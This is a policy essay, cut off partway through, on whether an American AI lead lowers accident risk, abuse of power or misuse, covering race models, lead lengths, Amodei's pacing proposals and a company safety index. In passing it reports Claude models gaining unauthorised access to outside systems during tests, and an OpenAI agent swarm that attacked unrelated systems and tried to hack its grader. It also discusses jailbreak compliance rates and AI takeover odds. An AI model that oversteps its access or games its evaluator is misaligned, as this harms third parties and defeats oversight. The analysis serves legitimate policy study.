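# Accident risk and abuse of power as two meanings of "safer" American AI leadership

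## What are the two claims inside "safer American AI leadership"?

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the American companies have a lead. A lead is the time by which one country's or company's best models are ahead of a rival's. Many American officials, executives and researchers believe this lead makes the world safer, and they use that belief to argue for export controls on computer chips, lighter regulation at home, or both. "Safer" can mean that American developers are less likely to lose control of the systems they build, or that whoever controls American AI is less likely to use it to dominate other people. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, and much of the evidence people offer for one is irrelevant to the other.

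Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, combines the two claims in one sentence. It argues that the political systems in which developers create the most advanced AI will shape the rules for the technology, and that those rules will affect "whether the technology is safe", whom it protects and "whose interests it ultimately serves". The first phrase is about accidents, at least on its most natural reading, and the last is about abuse. Whom the technology protects is also a question about abuse, because the threat under discussion is a government that turns AI against other countries' networks and armies.

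The paper attributes all of these results to one cause, the political system, but most of its evidence concerns abuse by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its main argument about accidents is that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. That may well be true, but the argument depends on how close the race is and would apply equally to a race between two companies in California.

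People arguing about these claims often bring up two features of American government, federal deregulation and democratic pluralism. Federal deregulation means that since January 2025, binding national rules on AI developers have been removed, blocked or replaced with voluntary terms. Democratic pluralism is the division of power among elected bodies, courts, states, parties, the press, companies and civil society, each able to check the others. Each feature could affect accident risk differently from abuse of power.

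### Accidents, abuse and misuse by outsiders

Accident risk is the chance that an AI system causes serious harm that the people in charge of it did not intend. In a small example from September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Chen (2026) reported the disclosure in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, written for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

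Some accidents are simple errors, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. The ones that worry AI researchers most involve misalignment, which is an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large network of numbers until it predicts text and other data well, then reward it for answers and actions they like. The system develops tendencies that fit the rewards but may differ from what the developers had in mind, and the difference may show only in situations its training did not cover. If the system is also capable enough to resist correction, the result could be loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop it.

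An aligned system, in this sense, pursues the goals its developers intended, whether or not those goals are good. A surveillance system that does exactly what a secret police force wants is aligned with its owners. Some writers instead use "aligned" for systems that serve humanity as a whole, but that usage assumes an answer to the question about abuse.

Abuse of power is the deliberate use of AI by those who control it, whether a government, a faction or a company, to dominate, repress or escape accountability. Anthropic gives the example of Xinjiang, in western China, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data collection and surveillance of communications to police ethnic minorities. The definition applies to any country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has drawn absolute red lines against democracies using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda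 at home, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, which suggests he thinks elected governments could also abuse it.

Third-party misuse is harm that outsiders such as criminals or terrorists do with AI, and it is neither an accident nor an abuse by those in control. Anthropic's 2026 threat-intelligence report, which Chen also describes, documents attempts to use Claude for scams, fraud, cyberattacks and biological misuse. A foreign spy agency is a third party if it misuses an American system such as Claude through a false account, but it is abusing power if it uses a model that its own government controls. The distinction is less clear for open-weight models, whose developers publish the underlying numbers, because anyone can download a copy and then control it, run it and alter it. It seems most sensible to count a criminal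 who strips the safeguards from such a copy as a third party.

Misuse needs its own category mainly because people often treat evidence about it as evidence about something else. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to show that Chinese developers are less responsible than American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting a model past its refusals), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This gap is relevant to risks such as fraud and bioweapons, but the test measures only whether an outsider can get harmful help, not whether the model pursues goals of its own or what the Chinese government would do with a model it controls anyway. At most, the result is indirect evidence about accidents, because a developer that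 neglects one kind of safeguard may neglect others.

The remedies also differ. Governments can fight misuse by monitoring what people do with AI, but such monitoring is also how a government might abuse AI. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Futurism, Amodei wrote that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". Semafor's account of the essay lists three dangers that match the categories here almost exactly: AI itself seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals creating bioweapons.

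### Where this way of sorting comes from

By 2019 analysts already commonly divided AI risks by cause into accidents and misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structure. Misuse means people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. Accidents come from systems behaving in unintended ways. Structural risk comes from the situation in which people build and use the technology, and it can do damage even if every system works and nobody means harm. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to cause a war that many of them entered defensively.

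The practical difference is in how to prevent the harm. Someone who sees misuse looks for a malicious person to deter or deny access to. Someone who sees an accident looks for an engineer who should have been more patient or competent. Someone who takes the structural view suspects that changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk.

Their strongest example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

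The division into accident risk, abuse of power and third-party misuse differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme in two ways. First, they put everyone with bad intentions under "misuse", including both a government that tracks dissidents and a gang that writes phishing emails. The division used here separates the two because which country leads in AI directly affects which government holds the best systems, but only loosely affects which criminals can get at them. Second, it treats structure as a cause of harm, not as a separate category. Competition can make an accident more likely, as it did at Uber, and it can give a government a reason or a pretext to abuse what it controls. The Uber death counts as an accident because nobody intended it, but that does not excuse the engineers, since a negligent developer can be entirely to blame for an accident.

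### A forum thread that asked for the argument

The view that American AI is better than Chinese AI is widely held but has had surprisingly little explicit defence. In April 2025 Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked whether anyone had written one. The question appeared in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. Tomás B. wanted a reason to prefer artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) under the US government to AGI under the CCP. For the sake of argument, Tomás B. accepted the premise that AGI "will be aligned with the national interest of a great power", and attributed it to Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among others.

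If, as the premise assumes, the system is sure to follow the national interest, nobody has lost control of it, and the only question left is what each government would do with it. Many of the replies compared governments. One commenter, sanyer, thought the comparison hopeless because any group that controlled a vastly superior AI would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country and could undo the democratic checks on its power. Thane Ruthenis allowed that earlier American administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia, but denied that this was true of the one in office. A commenter called Ben preferred American ideals to Chinese practice but worried that Americans consider their values universal, which he thought made worldwide domination by a single power more likely.

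Jackson Wagner rejected the premise in a reply that *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* quotes in full. He argued that before asking what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human), one has to ask whether the country's developers seem likely to produce an aligned one at all. He thought the United States left a lot to be desired on this and that China often seemed not to be thinking about the problem. He asked where one could find Chinese counterparts of the American and British government safety institutes, of the developers' published safety plans, or of the employees who had resigned in protest. Mitchell Porter answered with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems, though such papers don't prove that companies are careful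 in practice. Vladimir Nesov was more pessimistic, answering Wagner that, given the state of the science, the outcome would probably be about the same whoever went first.

Wagner's order is right for superintelligence, because if the developers lose control of such a system, the character of their leaders hardly matters any more. It suits today's AI less well, because the police in Xinjiang could use AI to abuse their power without anyone first solving alignment.

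The thread also contains misapplied evidence about misuse. Ram Potham argued that Chinese AGI would plausibly do worse on safety, and cited a test by the technology company Cisco in which DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of the harmful prompts. In the same test, two American models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, failed to block 96% and 86% of the prompts. Stephen Fowler pointed out that all three models did equally badly on chemical and biological prompts. The test is weak evidence even about misuse, and it doesn't measure alignment.

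### America instead of China, or America some months ahead?

Erich Grunewald made the most useful correction in Tomás B.'s thread when he wrote that people can hardly ever choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. He offered a better, though still flawed, model in which America gets AGI first either way, and the choice is whether China follows 6 to 12 months later or 3 to 6 months later. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 also differ in the size of America's lead. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in the good scenario, while Chinese models are "only a few months behind" in the bad one. In its announcement, the company raises the possibility of China overtaking America, but American models are still slightly better in the bad scenario.

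For accident risk, it matters a great deal whether America builds advanced AI instead of China or only before it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that American developers have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and Chinese developers a 10% chance. If only one country builds such systems, the risk is 5% with America and 10% with China, which is a strong reason to want America to win. But if both countries build them, and the chances are independent, the risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%, whichever comes first. Even if American developers are more cautious, their caution doesn't by itself make a later Chinese system safer. A longer American lead lowers the combined risk only if it changes one of the two chances, for instance because American developers spend the extra months on testing or Chinese developers adopt what they learn.

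On abuse of power, a one-year American lead changes the balance between states while it lasts, but it does not keep AI from the Chinese government. In Anthropic's own good scenario, China gets capabilities like those of the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, and can presumably use them against its own citizens then. Anthropic illustrates the value of the lead with Mythos Preview, its model of April 2026, which can find and link together software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese developer had built an equal model first, the CCP would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. That is a fair point, but it also applies in reverse. During the lead, whoever controls American AI holds a capability that no rival can match, and how reassuring that is depends on the checks on them at home.

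Talk of a race tends to leave out another alternative, which is that both countries slow down together. The Chinese experts Chen interviewed want some kind of cooperation because, they argue, a winner would face the same safety risks as everyone else. They have an obvious national interest in saying so, but their argument is correct about accidents.

### What officials and company heads have claimed

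Altman's *Washington Post* article of 25 July 2024, among the best-known arguments for American AI leadership, is almost entirely about abuse of power. He describes a choice between a world in which America and its allies spread the technology's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to "cement and expand their power" (quoted in Losey 2024, *The Future of AI*). He says such governments would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways of spying on their own citizens and build cyberweapons for use against other countries (extract in OODA Loop 2024). He also calls for "robust security measures", but the purpose he gives is to keep the American-led coalition ahead, rather than to prevent accidents (quoted in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*).

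Vice President JD Vance also made the abuse claim, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, and came close to rejecting the claim about accident risk. He told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, records his caveat that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". Vance accused authoritarian governments of using AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech. Unlike Altman in these extracts, he also saw a danger of abuse at home, from "massive players" in the industry who might use AI to control what people think. He promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

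President Donald Trump's remarks of 13 September 2026 are harder to classify. The day before, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and a reporter asked Trump whether it should. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he replied that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help address the technology's risks. Since the question was about moving too fast for safety, this amounts to a claim that leadership itself makes accidents less likely, though Trump did not explain how.

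Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, treated the two matters separately on the same day. He wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", which is about accidents, and he wanted America to keep its edge because losing it to China would threaten national security. In ABC News's account, he treats these as two aims that Congress has to meet together and does not suggest that keeping the edge will prevent accidents. Amodei goes further, writing in the January essay quoted by Futurism that building AI carefully enough that it does not threaten humanity is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

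## Does a longer American lead give developers time to prevent accidents?

Trump did not explain how winning would make AI safer, but others say a lead would give developers time for safety work. A developer needs months to find out whether a new model is misaligned, correct it and protect it from theft. If a rival is right behind, taking those months means losing first place. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety work before releasing a finished model and still release first. For this to prevent accidents, the leader has to choose to wait, no rival can be close enough to overtake it, and the extra months have to be enough to solve the problems.

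Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a well-known version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress years of progress into months, a process many researchers call an intelligence explosion. Developers would then have very little time to align systems much more capable than any they had studied. With a healthy lead over China, the United States could slow down at that point and use part of its lead to work on alignment. Aschenbrenner feared that the Americans would be unable to slow down if their lead were only a month or two.

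In May 2026, Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead and wrote that "it may be possible to lock in" the 12-to-24-month lead in its good scenario. That depends on the government closing loopholes in its chip export controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, or training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones. A longer lead should then relieve the pressure of a close race on companies and governments. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best while America is far ahead, mainly because a lead brings influence.

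### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, turns the worry about close races into a simple game-theory model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's caution.

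A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d, the laggard can overtake a leader that chooses caution s only by choosing caution below s − d. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − d to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than d/e, so the leader chooses s = d/e, or full caution if d is larger than e. The chance of disaster is then 1 − d/e, and it falls to zero once the lead is as large as the enmity.

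For example, let enmity be 0.6, the leader's capability 0.8 and the laggard's 0.5, which makes the lead 0.3. If the leader took every precaution, the laggard could win with caution just under 0.7. That is worth almost 0.7 to the laggard, compared with 0.4 for a safe win by the leader, so it would race. To prevent this, the leader has to drop its caution to 0.5. The laggard would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than letting the leader try (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The leader wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If the lead doubled to 0.6 or the enmity halved to 0.3, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

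This supports the case for a longer lead, but only over the nearest rival, whoever that is. The model also ends when someone wins, so it leaves out the risk that a slower developer later builds an unsafe system.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can giving teams information about capabilities. Suppose that two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that enmity is 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses caution of 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With three such teams, caution falls to 1/3 and the chance rises to 67%. If two teams know both capabilities, the average lead is 1/3 and the average chance of disaster is also 67%. Teams that learn they are nearly level become less cautious, and the extra caution of teams that learn they are well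 ahead doesn't make up for it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states over many rounds. Each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind can catch up. In each round, a state either waits until it understands the technology better or uses it. A state that uses the technology chooses between a weaker version that it understands better and a more capable one that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

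The results from Stafford and his co-authors give less support to the argument for a lead. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, the shared risk is lower than it would be if the laggard caught up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner a little way back can win only by taking a short cut. When the laggard cuts corners, the leader may take more risks as well, partly to finish before the laggard does something reckless.

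They also found that safety research can increase the total risk. Making a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer may tempt a state to use it instead of a weaker one. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. Enmity is the simplest of the three factors, because more of it either makes disaster more likely or has no effect.

America and China are fairly hostile to each other, and Chinese developers are capable, so the bad case is worth taking seriously. We can't use either model to predict whether a developer nine months behind would gamble or give up, because neither measures the lead in months. A two-year lead might be safer than a two-week lead, and a nine-month lead more dangerous than either.

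### Whose lead is it?

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American frontier developers were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap between American companies is smaller. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than "a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. After DeepSeek became prominent, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, compared with one in China.

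Suppose the leading American company finishes a model in January, the second American company matches it in March, and the best Chinese developer matches it in October. The national lead is nine months, the top of Wang's range, but the company's own lead is only two. It can spend January and February on safety and still be first. If it waits beyond March, it loses first place to another American company, not to China. The seven months between March and October can go to safety work only if the second company, and any others close behind it, also wait.

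Slowing China by another nine months, perhaps with stricter chip controls, would double the national lead but leave the leading company only two months ahead of its nearest rival, as before. This is a serious problem for the simplest argument, that a lead over China gives developers time. A better argument is that it gives time to American governments, which could impose the same delay on every American company without letting China go first. A longer national lead would make such a rule easier to adopt, but the safety would come from the rule.

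A company that sincerely cares about safety may still refuse to pause while its competitors continue. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called RogerDearnaley supposed that Anthropic gives rapid AI development about an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in anyone else's. If so, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping while others carried on. This reasoning is sound for one company considered alone, but every company that thinks itself the most responsible can use it, and if three companies do, all three will keep racing.

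Losing first place may hurt a company less than the race models assume, though. In practice, the second company to release a model still has customers and influence, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that a company can pull others towards better safety practices without being in the lead, if less powerfully. So a careful company in the example above might wait three or four months and survive, but it would not have stayed first.

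Some analysts think the gap in model quality is the wrong measure because America's real advantage is in computing power. Wang puts that advantage at roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* and argues that computing power will matter more as AI improves, because it can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a tenfold advantage is worth about one to two years. If so, America could slow down for longer than nine months and still recover.

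China might pool its compute while America could not, a difficulty Parrack also considers. If America had nine times as much compute as China but split it equally among three companies, each would have only three times as much as a pooled Chinese project. Another difficulty is that converting a compute advantage into years of lead assumes Chinese developers have to do the work themselves. Distillation and smuggled chips may help to explain why they are months behind rather than years.

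### How many months would be enough?

In a reply to Amodei's January 2026 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the overall chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%. He thought the chance would still be perhaps 20% if Anthropic led by three months, which he considered optimistic. With a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, he expected it to be substantially lower, though he gave no figure and did not think such a lead likely.

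These estimates are one person's judgements, and the drop from 40% to 20% can't be attributed to the three months alone, because his scenario also specifies which company is ahead. But they illustrate a view held by many safety researchers, who expect a short lead to help with problems developers already understand and a much longer one to be necessary for systems far more capable than people. Today's methods may not work on those systems at all.

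Greenblatt also suggested that democracies could use only as much compute to improve AI as their rivals do, and put the rest of America's compute into safety. He thought this would probably allow a moderate slowdown, but he worried that by the time AI systems do most AI research, progress may be so fast that even a five- or tenfold cut in compute would gain little calendar time. A lead also disappears if the follower can steal the model. He judged that the most capable states could get past the companies' security, so developers would have to use some of any lead to improve security before they use it for alignment.

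In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) is more hopeful about short delays. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time to work on alignment.

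In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI systems help with safety research. America's lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and try hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and the CCP seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as America could manage without losing.

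Amodei and Lifland mostly disagree about how close anyone is to knowing how to align a superintelligence, and measuring the lead can't settle that. On either view, the present lead is too short. Even Amodei's year or two is longer than Wang's six to nine months, so American developers would use up their whole lead and still need more time.

Developers also shorten the lead when they use it to wait. If American developers with a nine-month lead wait for nine months while Chinese developers keep working at the same speed, the lead disappears. It would probably shrink by less than that, because a follower that learns by distilling the leader's models will slow down somewhat when the leader does. But nobody should count the same nine months both as time for safety work and as a lasting military advantage over China.

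### Does chasing a lead make accidents more likely?

The discussion so far has taken the American lead as given. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider what happens when a country tries to gain one. They see three dangers: a rival might win, the competition might start a war, and people might lose control of the resulting AI systems. They regard the third as new, since countries in earlier arms races did not have to worry about their weapons taking control.

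Their argument about control begins with a government that believes the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. Such a government will treat every precaution as a delay, so it will remove rules that slow its developers down, and the developers will skimp on safety. Its rival sees this and has to assume the worst, so it speeds up too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

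The dilemma is worse with AI than it was with missiles or aircraft, because nobody can count AI capabilities. Rendall and his co-authors point out that tests of these capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, so the two sides may disagree widely about who is ahead. A country could be racing because its intelligence reports greatly overstate a rival's progress.

They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so America could start the race it fears. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. They would rather the United States put safety first, on its own and in cooperation with China.

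Anthropic, by contrast, describes the CCP as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and cites tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips. The two descriptions could both be right, since a country can want to lead in AI without racing to build a superintelligence. Wang reports that Beijing has focused on using AI in manufacturing, and that some Chinese researchers think combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than simply making better models.

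The best reply to Rendall et al. is that America can lengthen its lead without speeding up, because chip controls and measures against distillation slow the follower without requiring American developers to skip tests. This answers much of the argument about a race to the bottom. It is a weaker answer to the security dilemma, because a country that cannot buy chips may see this as hostile and become the frustrated but capable laggard that Stafford et al. worry about.

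Besides relying on holding China back, American companies try to build better models than one another as fast as they can. Amodei accepts that a company like his speeds up the whole field when it gets ahead, but he thinks the good it does by example outweighs this. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces other companies to race too, and that its safety standards are woefully inadequate even if the others copy them.

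### Amodei's plan for spending the lead

A lead doesn't guarantee that developers will take more time to prevent accidents, because they nearly always have another reason to hurry. Stafford and his co-authors begin their paper with the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but his colleagues kept worrying until the first test, in July 1945. They had hurried partly because they feared a German bomb, but they went ahead with the test even though Germany had surrendered in May. The war with Japan gave them another reason to hurry.

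Amodei's September 2026 essay is the most detailed proposal from the head of a frontier developer for using up some of the lead. He was alarmed by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, and which he thought had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

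He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether the developer kept its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

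In the example above, the second step would extend the available time from the company's two months to the country's nine. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because slowing down more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Only the third step could give developers more time than that.

In the November sequel he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing, which would stop companies from training or releasing more capable models unless safety had kept up. Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that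 the company wanted the time mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The law Amodei has in mind would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei calls all these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh.

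Six weeks is a large part of a two-month lead, so if the delay is real, Anthropic has given up something valuable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought someone inside would expose a fake pause. Evaluators with good access could settle such questions, which is a reason to start with Amodei's first step.

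A common speed limit on AI development also requires a way to measure progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for each company to promise not to cross certain limits until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, likes the idea of shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could presumably stay within a limit on loss and still build a much more capable model.

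Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants the industry to police itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf answers that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors paid them well, they would not be independent, and if they earned a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earned, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its fraud.

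Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks his proposals all happen to favour Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors at the time and not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. The sequel addresses part of this. In Parekh's summary, government testers or licensed outsiders could block both a model's training and its release, which is much more power than a desk in the office would give them. The sequel doesn't address the question about pay, and the head of the leading company is still proposing the rules. But someone who wanted to stop American companies from using up one another's time would also want common rules, so the benefit to Anthropic does not show that the rules are bad.

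Bauschard's objections are about China. He agrees that the United States can't just stop, but asks what it should lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots and more AI in its factories, and a small advantage in a general ranking may make no military difference. Developers also can't tell how much of America's lead they could give up to prevent accidents unless someone can say how large an advantage the country needs to keep.

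Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that AI will be an obedient tool of the Chinese state. The criticism seems a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first says that Chinese projects would run the risks of misalignment, then considers what China could do if it avoided them.

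Bauschard's most worrying point is that a large American lead could provoke China. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei's third step might reduce this danger, and in the sequel he welcomes a new hotline on which America and China can report AI incidents to each other. But he also wants the United States to maintain its controls on chip exports, and those will probably matter more than the hotline to Chinese leaders deciding whether they still have time to act.

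## Are American AI developers more careful than Chinese ones?

While America leads, American companies build each new generation of more dangerous systems first. How much that lowers accident risk depends on whether they are more careful than the Chinese companies behind them. The three leading American developers publish far more about safety than any Chinese company, and they probably take more precautions. But American companies differ more from one another in how careful they are than the two countries do on average. The evidence people most often cite against Chinese developers is also about misuse by outsiders, not accidents.

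### Grades for American and Chinese companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. A C is worth 2 points, a D 1 and an F 0.

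Four of the six areas matter most here. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on those tests. "Safety frameworks" are written plans for handling the risks a company finds. "Existential safety" covers plans and research, including alignment research, for keeping control of future systems. "Current harms" mostly covers how models perform on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards hold and what harm they have already caused.

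| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F | C- |
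| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last with 0.33. The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones averaged 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. Anthropic and xAI, both American, were two letter grades apart, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, would not say why the top three are all American. Interviewed by Krishan (2026) for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, he wondered whether they are good at safety because they are American or because they are the richest companies and have been at it longest. Experience can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic is about two years younger than Z.ai. Wealth may explain more, because a company short of chips has good reason to use them for improving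 its model before testing it. If wealth is the main cause, Chinese developers may become more careful as they get richer, and the chip controls that protect America's lead could delay this.

The institute's graders relied mostly on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It also sent every company a survey. Four of the five American companies answered, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did. To reduce the bias, the institute gave its graders a description of Chinese regulation in each area. It attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to that regulation rather than to their own safety leadership.

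### Published tests, written plans and outside evaluators

Chinese companies are weakest at publishing safety test results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results by the day of release. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

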